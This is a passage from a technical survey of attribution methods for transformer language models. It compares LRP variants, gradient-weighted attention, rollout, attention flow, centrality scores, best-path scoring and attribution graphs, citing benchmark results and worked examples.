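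Ali and colleagues used their method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a compact BERT variant, by explaining the difference between its positive and negative outputs on film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the output most strongly towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" were among the names that pushed it most strongly towards negative. They obtained these scores without swapping any names, so researchers can use the scores to choose which swaps to test, but not to establish the effects of those swaps.

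### What constant attention weights leave out

The main objection to CP-LRP is that it holds attention weights constant, so it misses a token's effect on where the model attends. Suppose a decoder reads "Red is 4, blue is 7. Blue is" and predicts "7", and that a single head does the lookup, with the second "blue" supplying the query that directs attention to "7". Changing this word to "red" would change the answer to "4". Yet through this head, CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to "7" and none to the second "blue".

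Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, address this by propagating relevance through the attention weights too. They keep the rule for normalisation and add three others:

- When the head multiplies an attention weight by a value, each of the two receives half the relevance.
- The softmax passes relevance from the weights to the matches by gradient × input: R(q_i) = q_i · (R(a_i) − a_i Σ_k R(a_k)).
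- Each match divides its relevance equally between the query and the key.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a bias, because a softmax over N tokens produces weights of 1/N even when all its inputs are zero. In the two-token example, their rules assign relevance of 1.24 and 0.09 to the tokens, 0.10 to the source of the query, and the remaining 1.03 to the bias.

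The new rules only partly solve the lookup problem. If the head places nearly all its attention on "7", the softmax is saturated and the two terms in the softmax rule cancel. The word "blue" again gets almost no relevance, and half of the head's relevance goes to the bias. A local slope misses the effect of replacing the word, just as it did for "superb" in the toy sentiment model.

In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, AttnLRP nevertheless did better than CP-LRP on large models. They removed tokens one after another, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMA 2 7B, the area was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient × input. The methods ranked in the same order on film reviews, with areas of 2.50, 1.72, 1.23 and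 0.12.

Achtibat and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer in a reading-comprehension passage. On Mixtral 8x7B, it did in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, the scores were much closer, at 94% and 91%. They attribute the large gap on Mixtral to its extra non-linear parts, which include a softmax that routes tokens to different expert subnetworks. This test assumes that the model relies on the marked answer, so it mainly measures plausibility.

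AttnLRP scores units inside the model as a by-product. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", a neuron that responds to text about cold was among the most relevant. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, and the model continued with a candy store instead. They changed both neurons at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of switching off the first.

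### Comparing the corrections

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions of LRP against gradients and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit splits the logit into contributions from the attention blocks and the MLPs. It traces the attention contributions back to the tokens, treating the attention weights as constant, but does not trace the MLP contributions any further.

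Their task was subject–verb agreement. They used a contrastive target, with the opposite verb form as the foil, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
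| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The best method depends on the model family, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The larger models they tested showed much the same pattern, except that AttnLRP clearly beat the gradient norm on BERT-large. Gradient × input did no better than chance on GPT-2 small. The gradient norm did well on BERT but little better than chance on Llama.

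Mistakes in the reference answers can affect benchmark scores as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in the sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. On a measure based on the subject's rank, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark with GPT-2 small, and 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected the answers.

A faster way to compute AttnLRP is to replace each product of two quantities with the sum of two halves of that product and hold one half constant. The output stays the same, but the gradient falls by half, which has the same effect as sharing the relevance equally between the two quantities. On BERT-base and Llama 3.2 1B, this ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

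A test against interventions produced a different ranking. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) masked one token at a time in BERT classifiers, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with the attributions. On SST, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 and AttnLRP only 0.22. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were almost tied at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

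Applying the constant-weights rule to some layers and the AttnLRP rules to the rest helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. propose that the softmax rule adds errors. For instance, when all the matches are equal, it may distribute relevance evenly across tokens that had no influence. The slope of the softmax can also poorly predict what happens when a token is removed.

The objection to treating attention weights as constant is right in principle, but the remedy can introduce a larger error than it removes. The evidence favours AttnLRP on the Llama and Mixtral models and CP-LRP on SST. Even on SST, AttnLRP did slightly better when tokens were deleted cumulatively rather than one by one. You et al. tested only BERT and some very small networks, so their result may not apply to current decoders.

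### Conservation does not guarantee faithfulness

A method can conserve relevance without explaining anything, for example by dividing the output equally among all the tokens. You et al. give a less obvious example, the product of 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP splits relevance equally at each multiplication. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Both sets of scores add up to the output of 24, but the highest score goes to 4 in the first case and to 2 in the second.

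Setting any one of the three numbers to zero reduces the output by 24, so these effects total 72. No set of scores could match all three effects and also add up to 24. When inputs depend on one another in this way, users have to choose between scores that divide up the output and scores that predict the effect of removing an input.

The same problem arises in trained networks. You et al. built two image classifiers that computed the same function but multiplied their attention matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, as its axioms require, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of removing single pixels, so implementation invariance does not guarantee faithfulness either.

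### Weighting attention by gradients

Other methods explain an output by combining attention weights with gradients, which make the explanation specific to that output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiply an LRP-style relevance score for each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They keep the positive products, average them over the heads, add an identity matrix for the residual connection and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. This last step, called rollout, traces attention through several layers.

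*Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers*, by the same three researchers, presents a second method that also covers encoder–decoders. It leaves out the LRP scores and multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Both methods discard negative products, so neither can show that "thin" counted against a positive verdict.

Chefer and colleagues designed the first method to preserve total relevance across layers, but Arras and colleagues note that it does so by rescaling the scores afterwards. The second method scored 0.821 on SST-2 in the activation test by Ali and colleagues, below even gradient × input. But on LLaMA 2 it scored 9.79 on the Wikipedia test, second only to AttnLRP.

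Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, replace the LRP scores with integrated gradients at every layer. For each layer, they integrate from a zero vector to the actual running vectors, normalise the token scores and multiply them by the gradients of the attention weights. They then combine the layers by rollout. Completeness holds for each layer's integrated gradients, but the later steps preserve it only approximately.

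On images, Mersha and Kalita's method scored 0.617 in an insertion test, where higher is better, compared with 0.567 for the first method of Chefer and colleagues. In a deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.215, compared with 0.237. For text, the quantitative test compared the method's scores with words that people had marked as evidence, which measures plausibility. The method needs separate interpolation steps for every layer, so a 12-layer model with 50 steps per layer requires about 600 forward and backward passes. Mersha and Kalita have tried it only on encoders.

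*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* targets decoders and combines three quantities for each token i:

score_i = M_i · (β · S_i + γ · K_i)

M_i is the share of attention that reaches the target from token i, traced through the layers and weighted by the size of the value vectors. S_i measures curvature, using second derivatives of the target's log-probability. K_i measures how far the next-token distribution moves when token i is masked. The experiments weighted S_i and K_i equally.

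Second derivatives can detect influence at a peak or a valley, where the gradient is zero but the function bends. They do not help on a plateau such as the two-number normalisation example, where the output is constant around the input and the second derivatives are also zero. Only the masking term could detect an effect there. Because M_i multiplies the other two terms, a token that receives little attention gets a low score however much masking it changes the output.

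HETA reported large gains on four decoders. In one test, which disturbs the input according to each method's scores, it reached 9.9 on Llama 3.1 70B, while the best of nine competitors reached 1.55. None of the competitors was a version of LRP, and HETA's masking term resembles the test's disturbance.

A second test joined a story passage to a science passage that answered a question, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words. The measure is the share of attribution on the science passage minus the share on the story. HETA's scores are never negative, so this difference cannot exceed 1, yet the reported values run from 4.25 to 5.10. They must be on another scale, which makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret.

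## Scoring tokens by their centrality in the attention graph

Centrality scores need only the attention weights, which the model computes anyway in its forward pass, while the methods of Chefer and colleagues also need gradients. Centrality scores therefore don't depend on which output the user wants to explain, so each token in a sentiment classifier's input gets the same score for the positive logit as for the negative one.

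### Attention received, rollout and flow

The simplest score averages the attention that a token receives from all n positions:

received(j) = (1/n) Σ_i a(i, j)

Here a(i, j) is the weight that position i places on position j. Take a decoder with three tokens and this attention matrix:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
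| From token 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The zeros come from the causal mask. The column averages are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.17. Token 1 has the highest average partly because three positions can attend to it, while only one can attend to token 3.

One layer's weights are also weak evidence about the original words, because earlier layers have already mixed the vectors. To measure the effect of this mixing in their six-layer verb-number model, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between these changes and the classification token's attention was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the sixth. In the upper layers, the attention weights were almost uniform.

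Attention rollout follows the weights back through all the layers. Because of the residual connection, the graph also needs an edge from every position to itself in the next layer. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads and give this residual edge half of the total weight:

Â_l = ½ A_l + ½ I

They interpret an edge weight as the share of information that passes along the edge. The share that passes along a whole path is then the product of its weights, and a token's total influence is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the matrices computes this sum:

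rollout = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â_1

The token scores are in the row of the rollout matrix for the classification token, or for the last position in a decoder. If both layers of a two-layer decoder have the example attention matrix, the last row is (0.21, 0.23, 0.56). Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, and it ignores the MLPs and the lengths of the value vectors.

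Attention flow instead treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) states that no edge may carry more than its capacity and that the flow into each node must equal the flow out of it, except at the source and the sink. A token's score is the largest possible total flow between it and the output position.

In the two-layer example, token 1 has three routes to the last position. The lowest-capacity edges on these routes have capacities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, so token 1 scores 0.35. Token 2 has two routes, each with a capacity of 0.15, and scores 0.30. Token 3 has one route and scores 0.75. Flow therefore ranks token 1 above token 2, whereas rollout ranks token 2 higher.

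On the verb task, both methods agreed with the replacement effects much better than raw attention did. At the top layer, the correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Flow had already reached 0.70 by the third layer, where rollout was at 0.51. Rollout gives more focused scores, but Abnar and Zuidema found that the extra focus did not make them more accurate. Flow is much slower. They estimate that doubling the number of tokens makes rollout take four times as long and flow sixteen times as long.

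### Random walks and PageRank

An average of the attention received counts every position's attention equally. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to attention from tokens that are themselves important:

s_j = (1/λ) Σ_i a(i, j) · s_i

where λ is a constant. The scores appear on both sides, so the usual way to compute them is to start with equal scores and apply the formula repeatedly until they settle.

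*Text Information Aggregation with Centrality Attention* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2020) builds centrality into text classifiers. A recurrent network processes the text, and a small additional network estimates how strongly each pair of words is connected. The classifier then averages its word vectors, weighting each by the word's centrality. Centrality therefore contributes to the prediction, whereas an explanation computes it afterwards for a model that didn't use it. On film reviews with ten possible ratings, centrality weights raised accuracy to 48.2%, from 43.3% with ordinary attention weights.

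The rows of an attention matrix add up to one, so λ is 1 and the formula describes a random walk. At each step, a walker at token i moves to token j with probability a(i, j), and s_j is the long-run share of time the walker spends at j. Erel and colleagues point out that the average attention a token receives is the probability that the walker lands on it after one step from a random starting token. They also show that adding the residual connection slows the walk but leaves its long-run distribution unchanged.

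With a causal mask, this distribution contains no information about the text. Token 1 in the example can attend only to itself, so a walker that reaches it never leaves. A walker at token 2 moves there with probability 0.5 at each step, and one at token 3 with probability 0.2. Every walk eventually ends at token 1, so the scores are (1, 0, 0). The same happens for any text, because the first token in a decoder attends only to itself and the softmax makes every later token give it some weight.

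PageRank avoids this result by letting the walker jump. It follows an edge with probability α and otherwise restarts at a token drawn from a distribution u, which is normally uniform:

π = α · πA + (1 − α) · u

With α = 0.85, the example's scores are 0.79, 0.13 and 0.09. The later tokens now have some weight, but the scores still fall from the first token to the last, largely because of the mask.

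TokenRank is this calculation applied to a single attention matrix. Erel and colleagues developed it for vision models, in which all patches of an image can attend to one another. They tested it on 5,000 photographs by removing patches in order of rank, starting with the highest. To remove a patch, they set its column in the attention matrices to zero. The table gives the area under the classification accuracy curve, averaged over several models in each family. A lower value means accuracy fell faster.

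| Patches ranked by | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Classification token | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best in every family, but its margin was large only on DINOv2. On CLIP and DINOv1, a ranking based on the central patch alone came within 0.01 of it. The test blocks attention to a patch instead of changing the image, so it measures importance inside the attention layers. The results don't show how well TokenRank works on decoders, where the causal mask changes the walk.

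### Discarding tokens with low centrality

Engineers also use centrality to reduce the computation a model needs. They use the scores to find tokens the model can do without, rather than to explain a particular output.

Wang, Dedhia and Jha (2023), in *Zero-TPrune*, rank image patches by a random walk without jumps and discard the lowest-ranked patches between layers. For DeiT-S, a small image classifier, this cut computation by 34.7%, raised throughput by 45.3% and lowered accuracy by 0.4%. In some heads, patches at the edge of the image scored highest, or all patches scored nearly the same, so Wang and colleagues leave out heads whose scores vary too much or too little. Background patches also sometimes outranked the main object. Removing near-duplicate patches before ranking reduced this problem.

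Language models keep the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* uses a version of PageRank to choose which entries to delete. Its random walk restarts more often at recent tokens, which partly offsets PageRank's bias toward the first token. In the three-token example, restarting only at token 3 lowers the score of token 1 from 0.79 to 0.62 and raises that of token 3 from 0.09 to 0.26. The method also multiplies each score by the length of the token's value vector, and it never deletes the sink tokens, which attract surplus attention whatever they contain.

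On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.4 with its full cache and 47.5 after this method removed half of it. With 90% removed, it scored 36.9, compared with 35.8 for the best competing method. But on Gemma 3 12B at 90%, both variants of the method did worse than TOVA, which uses only current attention. These tests are interventions, but they measure a token's general usefulness for later text, and a generally useful token can still have no effect on the answer that a user wants to explain.

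### The dispute over attention as explanation

Every score so far rests on the assumption that attention weights indicate which tokens matter for a model's prediction. Researchers were debating this assumption before tools such as rollout existed, mostly by studying older classifiers with a single attention layer. In these models, an LSTM reads the text in both directions and turns each word into a vector. The attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and the classifier makes its prediction from that average.

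Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of leaving a word out. The average Kendall rank correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, and the leave-one-out results were similar. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on long film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer.

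For the other property, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, the model originally put a high weight on "waste". They found alternative weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither heatmap can show which word was responsible for it.

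Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased individual attention weights and rescaled the rest, so that the averaged vector would not shrink in a way that never occurred in training. The weights often failed to identify the vectors that mattered most. The experiment isolates the attention layer from the network before it, so even weights that did identify those vectors could be a poor guide to the original words.

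Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote these weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternatives. A film review of average length has 179 tokens, and many different weighted averages of 179 vectors can produce the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations exist.

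They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to give every word the same weight. On a news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for normal attention. Changing the weights of a model that doesn't need attention reveals little about attention. On diabetes diagnoses from hospital records, however, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.
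- **Random variation.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On short film reviews, the attention weights stayed similar. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace less striking.
- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On long film reviews, the simple network's F1 score was 0.905 with the weights from the LSTM and 0.863 with equal weights.
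- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete model to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible. This worked, but the weights differed less than those found for one text at a time. When the simple network borrowed the adversary's weights, its score on long film reviews fell to 0.700.

On one dataset, about types of anaemia, the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931). The borrowed-weights test shows that attention picks out words informative about the correct label, but it does not show that the original model relied on those words.

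Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. In most papers in the dispute, the goal was to find the input words that mattered to a prediction, and the intended user was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed for this goal. They cover the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle. They also require only one extra backward pass. Researchers were even using gradients to judge attention, which raised the question of why they did not use the gradients themselves as explanations.

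Bastings and Filippova also describe an experiment that trained models to place little attention on certain words while still relying on them. A word can therefore matter even when it receives little attention. They still consider the role of attention a legitimate research subject, and they note that results from text classification may not carry over to tasks such as translation. Forcing all attention weights to be equal badly damages a translation model.

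Transformers differ even more from the models in this dispute because they have attention in every layer. The case for saliency is also an argument of principle, so it does not guarantee that a given gradient method will outperform a given attention score on a transformer. Gradient × input, for example, is a weak method for transformers.

### Why sums over paths favour early tokens

Rollout and flow both combine many paths, and in a decoder the number of paths from a token to the output depends on the token's position. Suppose a model has two layers and the output is at the last position. Information can only stay in place or move forward, so each path is determined by its position after the first layer. The last token has one path, because its information has to stay in place. The token before it has two, since its information can move in either layer, and the token two places back has three.

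Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, give the general formula. With L layers, a token d places before the output has

N = C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

routes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the output has 28 routes, and a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷.

If all edges have the same weight c, Jin and colleagues prove that the scores depend on position alone:

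rollout = c^L · N

attention flow = c · (d + 1)

Flow grows in proportion to distance because a token d places back has d + 1 routes that share no edge, and each can carry c. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for real attention matrices, whose weights are not equal. As the number of layers grows, the product of causal attention matrices approaches a matrix with all its weight on the first token, whatever the text contains. This happens more slowly if each token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens.

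The proof assumes a single head without residual connections or MLPs. According to Jin and colleagues, later theoretical work found that residual connections weaken the effect and often produce a U-shaped profile, with high influence at the beginning and end of the text.

These results leave open whether the preference for early tokens is an error. Wu and colleagues treat it as a real property of how attention combines information, and link it to language models' tendency to miss facts in the middle of a long text. Researchers can test whether a score is right to favour early tokens by changing tokens and checking whether the early ones have the largest effect on the model's answers.

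### Scoring a token by its best path

Jin and colleagues compared the path sums with a score that uses only one path. It uses the same graph as rollout but treats each edge as an electrical resistor with a resistance of 1/c, where c is the edge's weight. The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its edges, and a token's score is the inverse of the lowest resistance of any path to the output:

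RIFT = 1 / min_P Σ_(e in P) 1/c(e)

In the two-layer example, the best path from token 1 has a resistance of 1/0.15 + 1/0.25 = 10.7. The best paths from tokens 2 and 3 have resistances of 8 and 2.7, so the three scores are 0.09, 0.13 and 0.38. One weak edge is enough to give a path a high resistance, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100. A standard shortest-path algorithm scores all the tokens of a prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds.

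Jin and colleagues measured tokens' real influence by replacing them and running the model again. Most of their prompts contained short records such as "river: M" among unrelated text, and the model had to give the letter for one key. Some prompts required two lookups in a row, and in others the model had to give the first of two conflicting values. For another set, it had to give one-word answers from Wikipedia paragraphs.

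They chose 12 tokens in each prompt and replaced each one twice, each time with a random token of the same kind, such as another key or another filler word. For the lookup tasks, they recorded the change in the correct letter's logit relative to an unused letter's logit. For Wikipedia, they recorded the change in the answer's log-probability. They averaged the size of the two changes to get the token's measured influence.

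The models were three versions of Qwen3, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B. Jin and colleagues had first expected a different score to work, one that lets current spread over all paths at once. An exploratory round showed that the best single path predicted influence far better. They then fixed their method and their criteria for success before testing it on 576 new prompts. The table shows the average rank correlation with measured influence:

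| Task | Prompts | Best path | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two lookups | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across the nine combinations of model and prompt set, the best path's scores correlated with the effect of randomly replacing a token at 0.52 to 0.68. Gradient × input reached only 0.18 to 0.33 on the lookup tasks. Random replacements are a noisy measure, and the effects of two replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. The best path's correlations were 77% to 96% as high as those between two replacements.

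Attention flow hardly reflected the content of the prompts. It ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, but measured influence had little relation to position in most of the prompt sets. The preference for early tokens is therefore an error in the score for these prompts. It might be less of an error in texts where the opening determines the answer, such as a prompt that begins with instructions.

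The correlations overstate how finely the method can rank tokens, because much of its success comes from separating the records that contain the answer from everything else. On the lookup tasks, marking the tokens of the relevant records gave a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the method's 0.52 to 0.63. Among the remaining tokens, the best path had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.33, although those tokens' effects were small and noisy. On the Wikipedia questions, the method did better than marking the answer and the words shared with the question, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.67 for the two models, compared with 0.61 and 0.60. It also ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts.

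In at least 94% of prompts in every set, the best path stayed at the position of the token that held the answer through the early layers, jumped once to the final position and stayed there. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, the jump usually happened at layer 20 of 28 on the lookup tasks. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model reads the answer at this layer but have not tested this with an intervention. A simpler score, the strongest attention from the final position to a token in any layer, did nearly as well in some sets but clearly worse in others, by up to 0.20.

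The method has been tested only on one-token answers to prompts of at most 307 tokens, from models with at most 4 billion parameters. All but 128 of the prompts were artificial. The comparison used rollout and flow without the corrections for position that Abnar and Zuidema recommend and that *Attention Flows for General Transformers* introduces. It did not include AttnLRP, the strongest gradient-based method on several decoders. The scores are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a token that supports an answer from one that counts against it. Computing them also requires the full attention matrices, which the fastest attention implementations do not return.

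### Summing influence through generated text

A single path through the layers is less suited to long answers, where the prompt can affect the result through a chain of written steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, sum influence over all such chains with a method called CAGE.

The nodes of their graph are the sentences of the prompt and the response. (The name "attribution graph" more often refers to a graph of a model's internal features.) The edges come from an existing attribution method, such as integrated gradients or the effect of deleting a sentence, and not directly from attention weights. CAGE applies this method to each generated sentence to score the influence of every earlier sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If A is the matrix of these scores,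 the total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A contains the direct effects, A² the effects through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series is finite because influence runs only from earlier to later sentences.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences and the response has two. The first generated sentence depends 90% on prompt sentence 1 and 10% on prompt sentence 2. The second, which is the final answer, depends 80% on the first generated sentence and 20% directly on prompt sentence 2. Prompt sentence 1 has no direct effect on the answer, but CAGE gives it a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and gives prompt sentence 2 the remaining 0.28.

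Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were solving mathematical problems, answering questions that need several steps, and listing facts from the prompt. Walker and Ewetz deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the original output, which should fall quickly if the scores are right. CAGE did better than direct effects alone in every comparison. The average improvement was 16% on the mathematical problems and 11% on the other two tasks with the 8-billion-parameter models. Some gains were much smaller. With integrated gradients on the fact-listing task, the area under the probability curve for Qwen 3 8B fell only from 0.210 to 0.202.

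They also inserted irrelevant sentences into the math problems and checked whether the scores covered all the original sentences about equally. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. This result is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a model need not use every relevant sentence equally.

Summing over paths helped CAGE but made rollout and flow scores misleading, perhaps because the graphs have different shapes. In a decoder's attention graph, an early prompt token's routes to the output can pass through every later prompt position, so it has many more routes than a late token. In CAGE, edges lead only to generated text, so every prompt sentence has the same number of possible routes to the answer, regardless of its position. With two generated sentences in between, each has four: one direct route, one through each generated sentence and one through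 both. CAGE's edge weights also come from estimates of each sentence's effect on the output, so they are closer than attention weights to what the deletion test measures.

CAGE simplifies by assuming that influence passes through sentences in fixed proportions, as though the model were linear. It also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any sentence that made a later step less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping the negative scores made the explanations considerably less faithful, because positive and negative effects cancelled along the paths and the totals became unstable.

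## Scoring internal features by their influence in an attribution graph

Summing over chains of influence can also rank the steps inside a model. The nodes between the prompt and the output are then internal features instead of the sentences that CAGE uses. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an attribution graph for Google's Gemma 2 contains features that represent Texas, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas.

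### Autoencoders and transcoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for features in directions that combine many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a vector x from inside the model as

x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + error

Each v_i is the learned direction of one feature, f_i is the feature's activation, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error and the activations, so only a few features are active for any one token. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-70M. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the vectors had entries, but the error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

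An autoencoder describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a small number of active features, so it can replace the MLP. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues let each feature read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This cross-layer design shortens the paths through the graph. In the graph for one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

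The replacement is imperfect. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When it replaced every MLP, the top prediction stayed the same for only 50% of these tokens.

### Building the graph

To stay closer to the original model, they construct a separate linear version of it for each prompt:

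1. Run the original model and record the active features, the attention weights and the normalisation factors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add its errors on this prompt back in as constants. The output now matches the original exactly.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, as CP-LRP does.
4. Run a backward pass from a likely output token to every feature, embedding and error that feeds into it. Then do the same from each active feature.

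The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the gradient of t's input with respect to that activation. This is gradient × input with an internal feature as the quantity to explain. Everything between two features is now linear, so the edges into t add up to its input.

In one test, the 18-layer model had to abbreviate the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt already supplied the N, and the model added "DAG". The graph had three main paths, which started at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and ran through features that promote each word's first letter. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for one word, the features for its letter weakened, as the graph predicted.

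### Adding up influence over all paths

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If A is the matrix of these weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the total influence is the same sum over paths that CAGE computes between sentences:

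B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A feature's influence score is its entry in the row of B for the output logit. If the graph includes several likely output tokens, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities.

This kind of sum is called Katz centrality, after Leo Katz, who proposed it for social networks in 1953. Katz ranked people by all the chains of connections that lead to them and gave longer chains less weight. The influence score counts only chains that end at the output, and it needs no extra reduction for length because the graph has no loops. The formula resembles attention rollout, whose path sums favour early tokens, but rollout uses only attention weights, while the edges in an attribution graph estimate effects on features and logits.

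Suppose the logit draws 0.6 of its input from feature c and 0.4 from feature b, while c draws 0.7 from feature a and 0.3 from b:

| Feature | Direct influence | Influence through c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.58 |
| a | 0 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.42 |

Counting only direct edges would miss feature a completely. The totals add up to 1.60 because a path through c counts towards both c and the feature that feeds it. Influence scores therefore do not divide up the output as conserved attributions do.

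Now suppose that b suppresses c. The ranking uses absolute values, so b still scores 0.58, and the ranking doesn't show that its two routes partly cancel. With the signs restored, b's net effect in the rescaled graph is 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22.

The actual effect of removing b can be smaller still. If the numbers in the example are also the original edge values, c receives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and contributes 0.6 to the logit. Without b, c would rise to 0.7 and contribute 1.05. The logit would lose 0.40 directly and gain 0.45 through c, so removing b, the second most influential feature, would raise the logit by 0.05.

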